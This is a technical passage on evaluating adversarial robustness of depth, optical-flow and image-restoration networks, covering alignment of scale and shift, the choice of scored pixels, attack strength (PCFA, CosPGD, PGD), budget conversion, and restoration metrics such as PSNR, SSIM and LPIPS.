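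The depth error also depends on whether an attack decreases or increases the disparity. As the predicted disparity approaches zero, the predicted depth grows without limit, so a few pixels can dominate the mean depth error. Chen and colleagues clip predictions to each dataset's valid range before scoring them, so the largest possible error depends on where that range ends. When an attack increases the disparity, the depth error cannot exceed the true depth.

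Because depth is f·B divided by disparity, Wang and colleagues' attack looks like less of an improvement in metres than in pixels. They plotted the disparities that a network predicted under attack, and found that the older iterative attack had moved the peak of the distribution by about 30 pixels and theirs by about 180. If f·B is 400, a point 40 metres away has a disparity of 10 pixels. The older attack would change its predicted depth to 10 metres, and the newer one to about 2 metres. The disparity error is six times as large, but the depth error only grows from 30 to about 38 metres.

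*DepthVanish* (2025), which attacks stereo networks with printed patches, counts a pixel on the patch as a success if its disparity error exceeds KITTI's limit and its predicted depth is more than k times the true depth. For a near patch, the second condition is much stricter. At a true disparity of 80 pixels, KITTI's limit is 4 pixels, but doubling the predicted depth takes an error of 40 pixels. The rule also excludes errors that make the patch appear closer, which suits an attacker who wants an obstacle to disappear.

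### Scores that ignore scale and shift

Many models that estimate depth from a single photograph predict only relative depth, because a photograph of a street and one of a perfect miniature of it can look identical. Before scoring such a model, evaluators choose a scale a and a shift b that bring its output x̂ as close as possible to the ground truth x:

(a*, b*) = arg min Σᵢ (a·x̂ᵢ + b − xᵢ)²

The evaluator then scores the aligned prediction a*·x̂ + b*. If an attack doubles every depth, the best scale halves and the aligned output is identical to the aligned clean prediction, so the attack adds no error. The same happens if the attack moves every point 5 metres farther away and the evaluator fits the shift in depth.

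Some evaluators fit a and b in depth and others in inverse depth, which is proportional to disparity, so they ignore different attacks. *OpenDepth* (2026) fits in disparity and converts the result back to depth before computing AbsRel. Under that protocol, an attack that adds a constant to every disparity leaves AbsRel unchanged, although it tilts a level road and compresses the distant part of the scene.

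Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025), in *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, measured this effect by distorting the true depth maps of synthetic scenes in controlled ways. AbsRel, computed after alignment in disparity, did not change when the disparities were rescaled and shifted, but people who saw a photograph with a depth map noticed such distortions. They also found that all the widely used measures change little when a smooth surface becomes bumpy, although people see the bumps easily. An attack that covers a road with small false bumps could therefore get a low score on any of these measures. Wu and colleagues propose a measure that compares the angles between neighbouring surfaces, which responds strongly to bumps.

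The fitting method affects scores by as much as a successful attack might. Chen and colleagues found that, on identical predictions, the AbsRel of two strong models was 55 to 59% higher with least squares in depth than with a fit that gives less weight to outliers. Fitting a disparity model's predictions in depth nearly tripled its error. For comparison, the best AbsRel on public single-image benchmarks improved from 5.5% to 4.9% in two years.

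Outliers are a particular problem under attack because the attack creates them. Suppose ten pixels are all 10 metres away, the clean prediction is perfect, and an attack changes one predicted depth to 100 metres. *SpatialBench* scales predictions by the median ratio of true to predicted depth. Here the scale is 1, so nine pixels stay correct and δ₁ is 90%. A least-squares fit of the scale alone gives 0.17, which shrinks the nine untouched pixels to 1.7 metres and the attacked one to 17 metres, so δ₁ is 0%. AbsRel differs much less, at 90% for the median and 82% for least squares.

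Even models that predict depth in metres are sometimes aligned in the same way. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a survey, applies this alignment to all the models it compares so that differences in scale do not affect the result. Jiang and colleagues pooled the failures from 18 evaluations of metric models on unattacked photographs, and in 78.8% of them the shape of the scene was intact and only the scale was wrong, an error that alignment can conceal. Scale is an obvious target for an attack because it is these models' weak point even without one.

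Some evaluators keep the scale factor that others discard. Reporting it before and after an attack would show how much the scene had grown or shrunk. Another solution is to fit the scale a and shift b once, on the clean prediction, and apply them to the attacked prediction too. An attack that doubles every depth would then give an AbsRel of about 100%. That score is right for a robot that calibrates its depth model only once, but too harsh for one that recalibrates on every frame. For video, Chen and colleagues fit one scale and shift per sequence, so an attack that alters the scale in only some of the frames raises the error.

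Without ground truth, even the deviation from the clean prediction is poorly defined for a relative model. Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore do not compute it in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*. The standard measures depend on the scale and shift given to the clean prediction, which the output does not determine. If a point moves from depth 2 to depth 3, the relative change is 50%. Adding 10 to every depth gives an equally valid output for such a model, but the same point then moves from 12 to 13, a change of 8%.

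### Attacks on depth foundation models

Large models trained on many datasets, often called foundation models, now predict depth for almost any photograph. Attacks on these models treat scale inconsistently.

In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked VGGT, which reconstructs a scene as a cloud of 3D points from one or more photographs. They trained a network to produce perturbations that pull all the points towards the origin. To measure success, they compared the clean and attacked clouds using the Chamfer distance, which is based on the distance from each point to the nearest point in the other cloud. On CO3D, a dataset of everyday objects, this distance was about 2.0 under their attack and between 0.63 and 0.68 under random noise.

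VGGT's depth is only meant to be correct up to scale, but Song and colleagues describe no rescaling before they compare the point clouds. A much smaller but otherwise identical copy of the clean reconstruction would therefore count as severe damage, although alignment would reduce its error to zero. The attack did more than change the scale, since their example images show broken shapes and the predicted camera positions also got worse, but the Chamfer distance doesn't show how much of the error comes from scale alone.

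It also has a maximum, like the deviation under a zero-flow attack, because the cloud can't shrink any further once all the points are at the origin. The average distance from the origin was only 0.008 at the end of training, so the attack was close to this limit. That may be why 20 rounds of PGD, computed separately for each scene, scored within 7% of the trained network on CO3D.

Lao and colleagues attacked a depth predictor built on DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, using 648 indoor photographs. They ran ten rounds of PGD at 8/255 to increase the absolute difference between predicted and true depth. An attack can increase this loss by changing the overall scale, but an aligned score would remove that change. To do well on an aligned score, an attack would need to include the alignment in its loss so that it distorts the shape of the scene.

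*SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a printed patch that under red light looks more than 20% farther away than it is, and under green light looks closer than it is. Patches made for Monodepth2 (2019) achieved both effects in 84.8% of simulated tests on that network, but in none on MiDaS or on a model abbreviated "DeAny", probably Depth Anything. MiDaS predicts disparity only up to scale and shift, so "20% farther" has no meaning until someone aligns its output. A different alignment might change the success rate for the same patch and model.

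He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, state the effect as a percentage of the target's distance. They designed small scratches on the camera lens that turn headlights or reflections into streaks, which made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. They report that earlier patches on vehicles caused mean errors of more than 6 metres, and later full-body textures more than 10 metres. Those errors can't be compared with the percentages unless the distances are known, because an error of 6 metres is 60% for a car 10 metres away but 10% for one 60 metres away.

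### Which pixels enter the score

An average over the whole image can hide an attack on one vehicle, so many evaluators score only an object or a patch. They then have to fit the alignment's scale and shift on more than that area. Nugent and colleagues test how depth models react to changes in lighting, materials and camera position. By default they score only one object, such as a chair, and fit the scale and shift on that object alone. This isolates the object's shape, which is their aim. But if an attack makes a car appear 32% closer without changing its shape, the same procedure would cancel the whole effect. Fitting the scale and shift on the rest of the scene would preserve it.

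Studies of patch attacks on stereo networks often score the attack on the patch itself. *DepthVanish* does this, and *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* defines its goal on the same region. Scheurer and colleagues excluded the patch from their flow scores because its correct motion is disputed, but a printed patch in front of a stereo camera is a real surface with a measurable distance. Scores are needed both on and outside the patch to show whether it has disappeared and whether the damage spreads to its surroundings.

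*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole vehicle with an adversarial texture and reports the share of the region that the attack affects and a measure of how far the vehicle is from blending into the background. In the worst conditions tested, these were 0.463 and 0.091. The second measure is necessary because an attack can change the depth of a large area and still leave a clear outline of the vehicle.

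D1 also covers only pixels with valid ground truth, and laser scanners return no distance for the sky. An attack could therefore place a false wall in the sky without raising the ground-truth error, whereas the deviation from the clean prediction would include it. This can matter for weak attacks on stereo networks. Wong and colleagues found that at a budget of 0.002, about half a brightness step, most of the damage fell in limited regions. They suspect that areas with little texture, such as sky and foliage, are the easiest to corrupt.

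Some protocols also drop pixels where the prediction is invalid. An attack that makes the model output infinite or undefined depths could then improve the model's score, because the worst pixels are excluded. Chen and colleagues prevent this by choosing pixels from the ground truth alone and counting the whole test case as failed if the prediction at any of those pixels is not a finite number.

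## Attack strength: whether the measured change is near the worst case

A robustness score depends on the perturbation that the attacker's search found. If an attack changes a network's predicted optical flow by only 3 pixels, the network may be stable, or the search may have missed a perturbation that changes the flow by 30.

### What an attack proves

For every perturbation δ within the budget,

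M(f(x+δ), f(x)) ≤ D_max(ε),

so a measured deviation is a lower bound on the worst case. In a targeted attack the measured distance to target can only be too large. A high deviation is conclusive, because anyone can run the network on the perturbed frames and check it. A low one leaves the worst case open, and only a certificate could close it from above, which nobody yet has for a whole flow or disparity map.

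Schmalfuss and colleagues connect this to the Lipschitz constant, the largest Lipschitz quotient over all inputs:

L = max ‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

Computing a neural network's Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard, and upper bounds require a separate analysis of each architecture, which is difficult because optical flow networks vary so much. A lower bound is easier to get, by dividing the change in output by the change in input for any one attack. For example, an attack that pushed RAFT's output toward zero flow changed it by 29.31 pixels, with an average colour change of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two frames with three colours give six input values for every flow vector, so L is at least 29.31 / (0.005 · √6), or about 2,400.

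A larger budget can give a weaker bound on L. With an average change of 0.05, the same attack erased RAFT's predicted motion, producing a deviation of about 32 pixels but a ratio of only about 260. The deviation was larger, but the ratio was lower because the budget had grown tenfold and the output could hardly change any further. Reporting the deviation with its budget is therefore more informative than reporting only their ratio.

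The deviations that Oei and colleagues measured under rain, noise and other corruptions are also lower bounds on the worst case. They are probably much looser ones, since these corruptions aren't adapted to the network.

### The Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack

Schmalfuss and colleagues designed the Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack (PCFA, 2022) to get close to the worst case under an L2 budget. The budget is ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε√(2IC), where δ is the perturbation across both frames, I is the number of pixels per frame and C is the number of colour channels.

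1. Write each altered colour value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every w, and search over w. This change of variables keeps the colours valid without clipping.
2. Run the network on the altered frames and compute the EPE between its flow and the target.
3. Add a penalty μ · max(0, ‖δ‖₂² − 2ICε²), which is zero inside the budget and steep outside it. For most runs with the EPE loss, μ was 500,000.
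4. Update w with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients, and return to step 2. The attack takes 20 such steps per image pair.

When an attack uses a penalty to enforce its perturbation budget, the perturbation can still exceed that budget if the search stops early, so an evaluator should also check the final perturbation's size.

PCFA brought the predicted flow closer to zero than I-FGSM, the repeated gradient-sign attack that *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* had applied to flow. This held for every network tested (FlowNet2, SpyNet, PWCNet, RAFT and GMA) at all five perturbation budgets, which ranged from 0.0005 to 0.05.

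Part of that advantage comes from the way I-FGSM was set up. It took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it could never exceed the budget, but it also had no steps left to improve a perturbation once it reached the limit. PGD clips any perturbation that exceeds the budget, so it can keep taking steps. I-FGSM also worked under an L∞ bound, while the attacks were compared by L2 size. For the same average change, PCFA could make large changes where they did the most damage, but I-FGSM had to keep the change to every colour value within the same limit. The experiment shows that PCFA is stronger than a short I-FGSM run, but it doesn't show how PCFA compares with a long PGD run under the same L2 bound.

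### CosPGD and its pixel weights

PGD adds up the losses of all pixels, so it can keep increasing the error where the output is already wrong and leave other areas untouched. In CosPGD, Agnihotri and colleagues multiply each pixel's loss ℓᵢ by a weight. An untargeted attack maximises

Σᵢ cos(ψ(f(x+δ)ᵢ), ψ(yᵢ)) · ℓᵢ,

where y is the ground truth, and a targeted attack minimises

Σᵢ (1 − cos(ψ(f(x+δ)ᵢ), ψ(tᵢ))) · ℓᵢ.

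The function ψ is the softmax, and everything else is as in PGD.

CosPGD's weights suit semantic segmentation, where the softmax gives the probability of each class and the reference is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Once the network is confidently wrong about a pixel, that pixel's weight approaches zero and the attack concentrates on other pixels. The usual score, mean intersection over union, measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, so increasing the error on a pixel that is already misclassified does not lower it. On DeepLabV3, 100 steps of PGD lowered this score to 7.01%, and 100 steps of CosPGD lowered it to 0.005%.

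For flow, the softmax treats horizontal motion u and vertical motion v as two competing classes, so its result depends only on the difference u − v. Suppose the true flow at a pixel is (10, 0). An attack that changes the prediction to (30, 0) causes an error of 20 pixels but leaves the softmax weight on u at almost exactly 1. Changing the prediction to (0, 10) instead causes a smaller error, about 14 pixels, yet the weight drops to almost 0.

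With a target of zero flow, the weight is 0.09 when u and v differ by 1 pixel, 0.20 when they differ by 2, and about 0.29 for any difference of 5 or more. Most pixels with fast horizontal motion therefore start with the same weight. Equal weights make no difference to an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, so CosPGD should behave like PGD until the flow has come close to zero. The results for RAFT on KITTI, with a budget of 8/255, fit this:

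| Steps | PGD, distance to zero flow | CosPGD, distance to zero flow | PGD, deviation | CosPGD, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.7 px | 20.6 px | 11.4 px | 11.2 px |
| 5 | 14.4 px | 14.3 px | 17.8 px | 17.7 px |
| 10 | 10.5 px | 9.0 px | 22.1 px | 23.4 px |
| 20 | 8.1 px | 6.5 px | 24.6 px | 25.8 px |
| 40 | 7.3 px | 4.8 px | 25.0 px | 27.4 px |

After 40 steps, CosPGD's largest per-pixel distance was also well below PGD's. So the weighting helps a long targeted attack on flow, even though the weight is a poor measure of distance. CosPGD was still improving between 20 and 40 steps, so it could probably get closer to the target than 4.8 pixels.

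In untargeted attacks on flow, the two methods reached about the same mean error. This is unsurprising, because the mean has no upper limit and an attack can raise it by moving a few vectors a long way. Agnihotri and colleagues also report that CosPGD had a lower outlier rate, which their formula defines as the share of pixels whose error exceeds a limit. Since the means were about equal, fewer outliers suggest that CosPGD's error was concentrated in fewer pixels, unless errors below the limit make up much of the mean. They conclude instead that CosPGD spreads smaller changes over more pixels.

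The deblurring results are also mixed. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked NAFNet and a simpler "Baseline network" (both from 2022) on GoPro, a set of blurred photographs with sharp originals. The figures are PSNR against the sharp image, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Steps | Baseline, PGD | Baseline, CosPGD | NAFNet, PGD | NAFNet, CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.15 dB | 10.15 dB | 10.27 dB | 8.67 dB |
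| 10 | 8.71 dB | 8.71 dB | 8.66 dB | 6.68 dB |
| 20 | 7.85 dB | 7.85 dB | 5.95 dB | 5.81 dB |

Under PGD, NAFNet looks slightly more robust than the Baseline network after five steps but clearly less robust after 20. CosPGD shows NAFNet as less robust from the start. By step 20, though, PGD is nearly as strong as CosPGD on NAFNet, and the two attacks are indistinguishable on the Baseline network. On a NAFNet trained to resist attacks, PGD was stronger at five steps (15.76 dB against 17.33 dB for CosPGD) and at ten (13.91 against 14.68), and CosPGD was stronger only at 20 (12.30 against 12.73 for PGD).

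The weights can hardly matter for colours. If all values lie between 0 and 1, a pixel that changes from black to white keeps a weight of 1, and even one that changes from pure red to cyan keeps a weight of 0.67. This explains the ties on the Baseline network but makes the large early gap on NAFNet hard to explain, though attacked outputs outside the valid colour range might account for it.

### Comparing the two attacks

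In an appendix, Agnihotri and colleagues compare CosPGD with PCFA under PCFA's own settings, with an L2 bound, the change of variables, 20 steps and a separate perturbation for each image. They call the performance of the two "very comparable". But the printed numbers for PCFA are nearly the reverse of those that Schmalfuss and colleagues had published:

| PCFA against RAFT on KITTI | Distance to target | Deviation |
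|---|---|---|
| Zero flow, Schmalfuss and colleagues | 3.54 px | 29.31 px |
| Zero flow, CosPGD appendix | 29.17 px | 3.63 px |
| Reversed flow, Schmalfuss and colleagues | 18.84 px | 47.99 px |
| Reversed flow, CosPGD appendix | 48.93 px | 17.81 px |

If the appendix's values are labeled correctly, the two attacks it describes barely worked. The zero-flow values resemble those of a universal perturbation, but the reversed-flow values don't, because the universal perturbations of Schmalfuss and colleagues stayed about 60 pixels from the reversed-flow target. The most likely explanation is that Agnihotri and colleagues swapped the two column labels.

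The conclusion still holds with the labels corrected. On RAFT, CosPGD got to within 3.75 pixels of zero flow and PCFA to within 3.63. On PWCNet, CosPGD did better, getting to within 3.25 pixels compared with 3.47 for PCFA. Because the two attacks shared a budget and a way of keeping colours valid, their agreement is weaker evidence that they found the worst case than agreement between two unrelated searches would be.

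### Converting budgets

Scores from different attacks are comparable only under the same budget, but papers state budgets in different norms. PCFA's usual ε of 0.005 is a root-mean-square change of 1.3 brightness steps out of 255. The common L∞ bound of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 steps, about six times as much.

The factor of six is only a rough guide, because neither budget contains the other. An L∞ attack that changes every value by the maximum allowed far exceeds PCFA's budget. But PCFA could use its whole budget to change about 70 of a KITTI pair's 2.8 million colour values from minimum to maximum, which the L∞ bound doesn't allow. The comparison is certain only when both bounds have the same numerical value ε. Every perturbation with |δᵢ| ≤ ε also has a root-mean-square change of at most ε, so the worst case under the L2 bound is then at least as bad as under the L∞ bound.

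Even a rough conversion can reveal a weak search. After 40 steps at 8/255, CosPGD was still 4.8 pixels from zero flow on RAFT, while PCFA got to within 3.54 pixels with an average change about one-sixth as large. This suggests that the L∞ search missed much stronger perturbations, but doesn't prove it, because the two studies used different KITTI images and differently trained versions of RAFT. An evaluator could check by clipping PCFA's perturbation at 8/255 and running the network on the result. The clipped version would be a valid L∞ attack, and it should work almost as well as the original if few values exceed the limit.

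Patches need a conversion of their own. If a patch covers P of the I pixels in each frame and changes their values by b on average, its root-mean-square change over the frame is at least

√(P/I) · b.

A round patch 102 pixels wide covers about 1.75% of a KITTI frame. Schmalfuss and colleagues guess that it changes colour values by 3 to 30% of the range, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.4 to 4% over the whole frame. PCFA's change of 0.5% is near the lower end, yet its universal perturbations moved all five networks' flow further than the patches did. This supports their view that restricting a patch's shape and position weakens it, although their guess spans a factor of ten.

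Mistakes in units are harder to spot. The example configuration in Agnihotri and colleagues' DISPBENCH sets epsilon to 8, in brightness steps, but the step size to 0.01, as a fraction of the colour range. While testing CosPGD, Agnihotri and colleagues found an error of this kind in the public code for a segmentation defence that Xu, Zhao and Jia published in 2021. The attack assumed colour values from 0 to 1, but the images used 0 to 255, which invalidated the published robustness figures. With the error fixed, ten steps of CosPGD cut the defended network's score from 75.98% to 23.04%.

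### One perturbation for each image pair or one for all

A universal perturbation δ has to work on many image pairs, so its average deviation over n pairs cannot exceed the average of the separate worst cases:

max over δ of (1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(δ) ≤ (1/n) Σⱼ max over δ of Dⱼ(δ)

A universal perturbation can be much weaker than one optimised for each input. On KITTI, PCFA brought RAFT's predictions to within 3.76 pixels of zero flow with a separate perturbation for each image pair, but only to within 28.88 pixels with a universal one. Schmalfuss and colleagues optimised and tested the universal perturbation on the same images, so a failure to generalise to new scenes can't explain the difference. A universal result applies to an attacker who must prepare the perturbation in advance. It is a very loose lower bound on what an attacker could achieve by adapting the perturbation to each frame.

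The universal results also show that the search missed better solutions. A search that can use a different pattern for each of the two frames can also make them equal, so its best result should be at least as good as that of a search restricted to identical patterns. Yet the restricted search got closer to zero flow on all five networks (27.17 against 28.49 pixels on GMA, for example). The same happened on PWCNet with separate perturbations for each frame pair, where identical patterns reached 3.82 pixels and independent ones 4.28.

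Perturbations made for another network can also show that an attack falls short of the worst case. When Schmalfuss and colleagues applied universal perturbations to new KITTI images, the one optimised on RAFT changed GMA's flow by 3.95 pixels, while the one optimised on GMA itself changed it by 3.81. An attacker with full access to GMA could have used RAFT's perturbation, so GMA's score should be at least 3.95.

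### Checks on a weak search

The easiest check is to run the attack for longer and plot the score against the number of steps. If the curve is still rising, the score reflects the step count more than the model. On RAFT, an evaluator who stopped PGD after five steps would have reported a deviation of 17.8 pixels, while 40 steps of CosPGD reached 27.4.

A flat curve doesn't show that an attack is near the worst case, because the search can settle on a poor solution. PGD levelled off near 7.3 pixels from the target of zero flow, while CosPGD reached 4.8. Agnihotri and colleagues also attacked a segmentation network trained for robustness, at 8/255. After ten steps, CosPGD had lowered the network's score to 43.73%, slightly further than SegPGD, an attack designed for segmentation, which had lowered it to 44.46%. After 300 steps, SegPGD was ahead, with a score of 38.69% against 39.52% for CosPGD.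 The strongest attack in a short run may not be the strongest in a long one, so it is worth running several attacks and keeping the highest deviation for each image.

The choice of loss also affects how close an attack gets to its target. On RAFT, PCFA ended 3.54 pixels from zero flow with the EPE as its loss and 7.46 pixels away with the squared error. Only the loss and the penalty weight differed between the two attacks.

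Restarts from different random noise show how much a score depends on the starting point. In the comparison of CosPGD and PCFA, three random seeds changed the distance to zero flow on KITTI by only about 0.1 pixels. The result is therefore repeatable, but all three runs may have the same weakness. When runs differ, the largest change for each image gives the tightest lower bound on the worst case. Scheurer and colleagues trained four patches for every configuration and averaged their results before choosing the strongest configuration, so their figures understate what the best patch could do.

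A larger budget can never reduce the worst-case deviation, so if the measured deviation falls as the budget grows, the attack has failed to find the worst case at the larger budget. When the target is zero flow, a large enough budget lets the attacker turn both frames into the same grey image. An attack that still leaves substantial predicted motion at that budget has probably failed, unless the network predicts motion between identical images. An attack should also beat random noise of the same size, although even a weak attack can do that.

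If the model includes a defence, the attack has to take it into account. Scheurer and colleagues tested FlowNetC with ILP, the defence that paints over suspicious regions. A patch optimised against the undefended network moved the defended network's flow by 4.66 pixels, while a patch optimised against ILP moved it by 55.26. Ordinary gradient search doesn't work through ILP, because operations such as thresholding and inpainting provide no useful gradient. The researchers therefore ran the defence normally in the forward pass but replaced most of these operations with pass-through functions when computing gradients. They also penalised strong contrasts in the patch to keep the defence from detecting it.

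Even an attack tailored to the defence may not be the strongest. On the patch-resistant version of FlowNetC with ILP, the patch designed to evade ILP caused a deviation of 3.25 pixels, while a patch designed to evade the other defence, LGS, caused a deviation of 4.21 pixels.

### What recent benchmarks run

The 2025 DISPBENCH benchmark for stereo networks offers FGSM, PGD, CosPGD, BIM (PGD without the initial noise) and APGD (which adjusts the step size during the search). In their examples, Agnihotri and colleagues use 20 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 8/255. The steps total about six times the budget, so the search can reach the limit and continue, unlike in the I-FGSM runs against flow networks. But each step is about a third of the budget, which is coarse for fine adjustments unless APGD shrinks it. All the attacks are untargeted in the current version, and the results are in an appendix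 because the study concentrates on ordinary corruptions.

The five attacks may also amount to fewer than five independent checks. Disparity is a single number at each pixel, and the softmax of a single number is always 1. If the softmax is applied to each pixel's output, as the CosPGD formula prescribes, the weight would be 1 everywhere and untargeted CosPGD would be identical to PGD. Targeted CosPGD would have a weight of 0 everywhere and therefore no gradient. DISPBENCH describes the function only as producing a distribution over the predictions, so its code may apply the softmax across something else, such as neighbouring pixels.

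For optical flow, Agnihotri and colleagues ran nine attacks on 57 trained models in *FlowBench*, also from 2025. Running so many attacks on so many models limits how long each attack can run. In the CosPGD experiments, a 40-step attack against RAFT on both versions of Sintel took about ten hours on one GPU, while a three-step attack took 74 minutes. At about ten hours per model, one 40-step attack on all 57 models would take about 24 days on one GPU, and restarts or a second loss function would add to that.

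## Restored images: separating model failure from a changed problem

Image restoration is the hardest task to score under attack, because many sharp images can turn into the same degraded one. If a deblurring network returns a different picture after an attack, it may have failed, or the altered input may be exactly what a camera would record of a slightly different scene, in which case the network was right to change its output. In restoration, even an invisible perturbation can change the correct answer, whereas evaluators of optical flow usually assume that a faint one does not.

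### A correct inverse that looks vulnerable

Suppose a blur reduces one frequency in the image, such as a pattern of fine stripes, to a tenth of its strength and leaves the rest unchanged. The exact inverse of this blur strengthens the stripes tenfold. An attacker adds faint stripes to the blurred image, with a root-mean-square (RMS) strength of 0.02 on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

- Change in the input: 0.02, which is a PSNR of −20 · log₁₀(0.02) = 34 dB
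- Change in the output: 0.2, which is a PSNR of 14 dB

The inverse has handled its input correctly, even though the deviation and the ground-truth error are both 0.2, which makes the attack look like a clear success. If the scene had really contained extra stripes with a strength of 0.2, the camera would have recorded exactly this input, and an inverse that ignored the faint stripes would have been wrong.

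A more cautious method could strengthen the stripes fivefold instead of tenfold. That would halve the damage, to 0.1 (20 dB), but also restore only half of the real stripes in every unattacked image.

*The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024) describes two properties of a good restoration that help to distinguish model failure from a changed problem. The output should look like a natural image and be consistent with the input, which means that degrading it again gives the input back. An attacked output with both properties is a valid answer to the altered input. If it lacks either, the model has failed. The exact inverse always passes the consistency check, since blurring its output reproduces the attacked input. The check is harder to apply when the degradation includes random noise, because one sharp image can then produce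 many different inputs.

*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (Yan, 2022) builds a similar condition into its attack on denoisers. Natural noise averages to zero, so if an attacker brightens the whole image, a good denoiser should return a brighter image. The attack therefore allows only perturbations that average to zero. This rules out a change in overall brightness, but faint stripes also average to zero, and a denoiser can't always distinguish added stripes from stripes that belong to the scene.

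Some attacks avoid the problem because they do not change the degraded image. Dai and Jiang altered only the texture image, so the low-resolution image still had the same correct answers, and DATSR's loss of 10.64 dB must be a model failure. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, the attacker tampers with the model's weights rather than its input, so the failure is also the model's.

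### Comparing the output with the unrestored input

A user can always skip the restoration and keep the degraded image. An attack has made the model worse than useless if

M(f(x+δ), y) > M(x+δ, y),

where M is a distance and y is the sharp original.

In the linear example, whether the attacked output is better than the unrestored image depends on how strong the stripes in the original were. If their strength was 0.3, the blur reduced it to 0.03, so the unrestored image is off by 0.27, give or take the attacker's 0.02. The exact inverse is off by 0.2 under attack, which is still better than doing nothing. If the original strength was 0.1, the unrestored image is off by only about 0.09, and the attacked output is worse because it is still off by 0.2.

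Papers often report only the PSNR of the output before and after the attack. In *Unrevealed Threats*, Zhai, He and colleagues (2024) attacked five networks that correct the colours and contrast of underwater photographs. The PSNR of one network, FUnIEGAN, fell from 27.49 to 6.60 dB on one dataset and from 23.16 to 20.14 dB on another. The 20.14 dB output is still an improvement only if the unenhanced photographs have a lower PSNR. The 6.60 dB output is easier to judge, because even a plain mid-grey rectangle scores at least 6.02 dB against any photograph, since no colour value is more than half the scale away from grey.

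These figures should be read with some caution. In one of the three datasets, the "ground truth" is an output selected from those of several older enhancement methods, so a low PSNR there means that the restored image differs from that particular enhancement. The attack's equation in the text limits the total change, but the printed pseudocode limits only the size of each step. If the code follows the pseudocode, 20 steps of 2/255 could change a colour value by 40/255 or more, although the largest nominal budget is 8/255.

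### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS as measures of success

PSNR depends only on the size of the squared error. Making an image brighter by 0.1 everywhere gives 20 dB, and so does adding random speckle with an RMS strength of 0.1, although the speckle does far more harm to fine detail.

SSIM separates these cases by comparing small windows of the two images:

SSIM(a, b) = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐᵦ + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂))

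μₐ and μ_b are the mean brightnesses of the windows, σₐ² and σ_b² are their variances, σₐᵦ is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. In a window with mean brightness 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the brighter version scores about 0.98 and the speckled one about 0.7.

LPIPS passes both images through a pretrained neural network and measures how far apart their internal features are, so a lower value means more similar images. It suits restoration because it can stay low when fine texture looks right but doesn't match the original pixel by pixel. But since LPIPS relies on a neural network, an attacker can exploit that network's weaknesses too. An attack that maximises LPIPS may find output changes that raise the score sharply but that people barely notice. An attacker could also hide visible damage by keeping LPIPS low, so it is safer to judge an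 attack by a measure that it did not optimise.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification and Fine-tuning for Robust UDC Image Restoration*, compared two attack objectives on networks that clean up photographs taken by a camera underneath a phone's display. One attack maximised the mean squared error (MSE) and the other maximised LPIPS, both relative to the clean prediction. The scores for four of their seven networks were:

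| Network | SSIM, clean | SSIM, MSE attack | SSIM, LPIPS attack | PSNR, clean | PSNR, MSE attack | PSNR, LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCNet | 0.960 | 0.907 | 0.765 | 35.2 dB | 30.2 dB | 29.9 dB |
| UDCUNet | 0.937 | 0.660 | 0.694 | 27.4 dB | 22.9 dB | 24.3 dB |
| BNUDC | 0.892 | 0.551 | 0.723 | 24.9 dB | 14.6 dB | 22.4 dB |
| SRUDC | 0.834 | 0.648 | 0.516 | 21.9 dB | 20.7 dB | 19.9 dB |

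The LPIPS attack lowered DISCNet's SSIM much more than the MSE attack did, while on UDCUNet the MSE attack was slightly stronger. The two attacks gave DISCNet almost the same PSNR. An evaluator who ran only the MSE attack would have concluded that DISCNet preserves structure almost perfectly.

In Song and colleagues' results, DISCNet and SRUDC did worse under the LPIPS attack, while BNUDC did worse under the MSE attack. This contradicts their statement that DISCNet and BNUDC are the networks more vulnerable to the LPIPS attack, which they attribute to training with a loss similar to LPIPS.

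DISCNet's 0.907 is probably also far from its worst case. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, its SSIM fell to 0.207 and its PSNR to 15.2 dB. But that attack has no fixed budget, so its perturbations may have been larger.

### Attacks on deblurring networks

*On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration* (Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on Restormer, a 2022 deblurring network, and NAFNet, a simplified relative, using the GoPro photographs, a budget of 8/255 and steps of 0.01. The table shows PSNR against the sharp photograph under CosPGD, which weights each pixel by its current error. Plain PGD gave nearly the same figures for Restormer.

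| Network | No attack | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 31.99 dB | 11.36 dB | 9.05 dB | 7.59 dB |
| Restormer, adversarially trained | 30.25 dB | 24.49 dB | 23.48 dB | 21.58 dB |
| NAFNet | 32.87 dB | 8.67 dB | 6.68 dB | 5.81 dB |
| NAFNet, adversarially trained | 29.91 dB | 17.33 dB | 14.68 dB | 12.30 dB |

Restormer's 7.59 dB corresponds to an RMS error of about 0.42, compared with 0.025 without an attack. The output must have changed by at least 0.39, while the input changed by at most 0.031, so the network amplified the perturbation at least twelvefold. For NAFNet the factor is at least 15. The correct inverse in the linear example amplified its input tenfold, so factors of this size don't prove that the networks failed.

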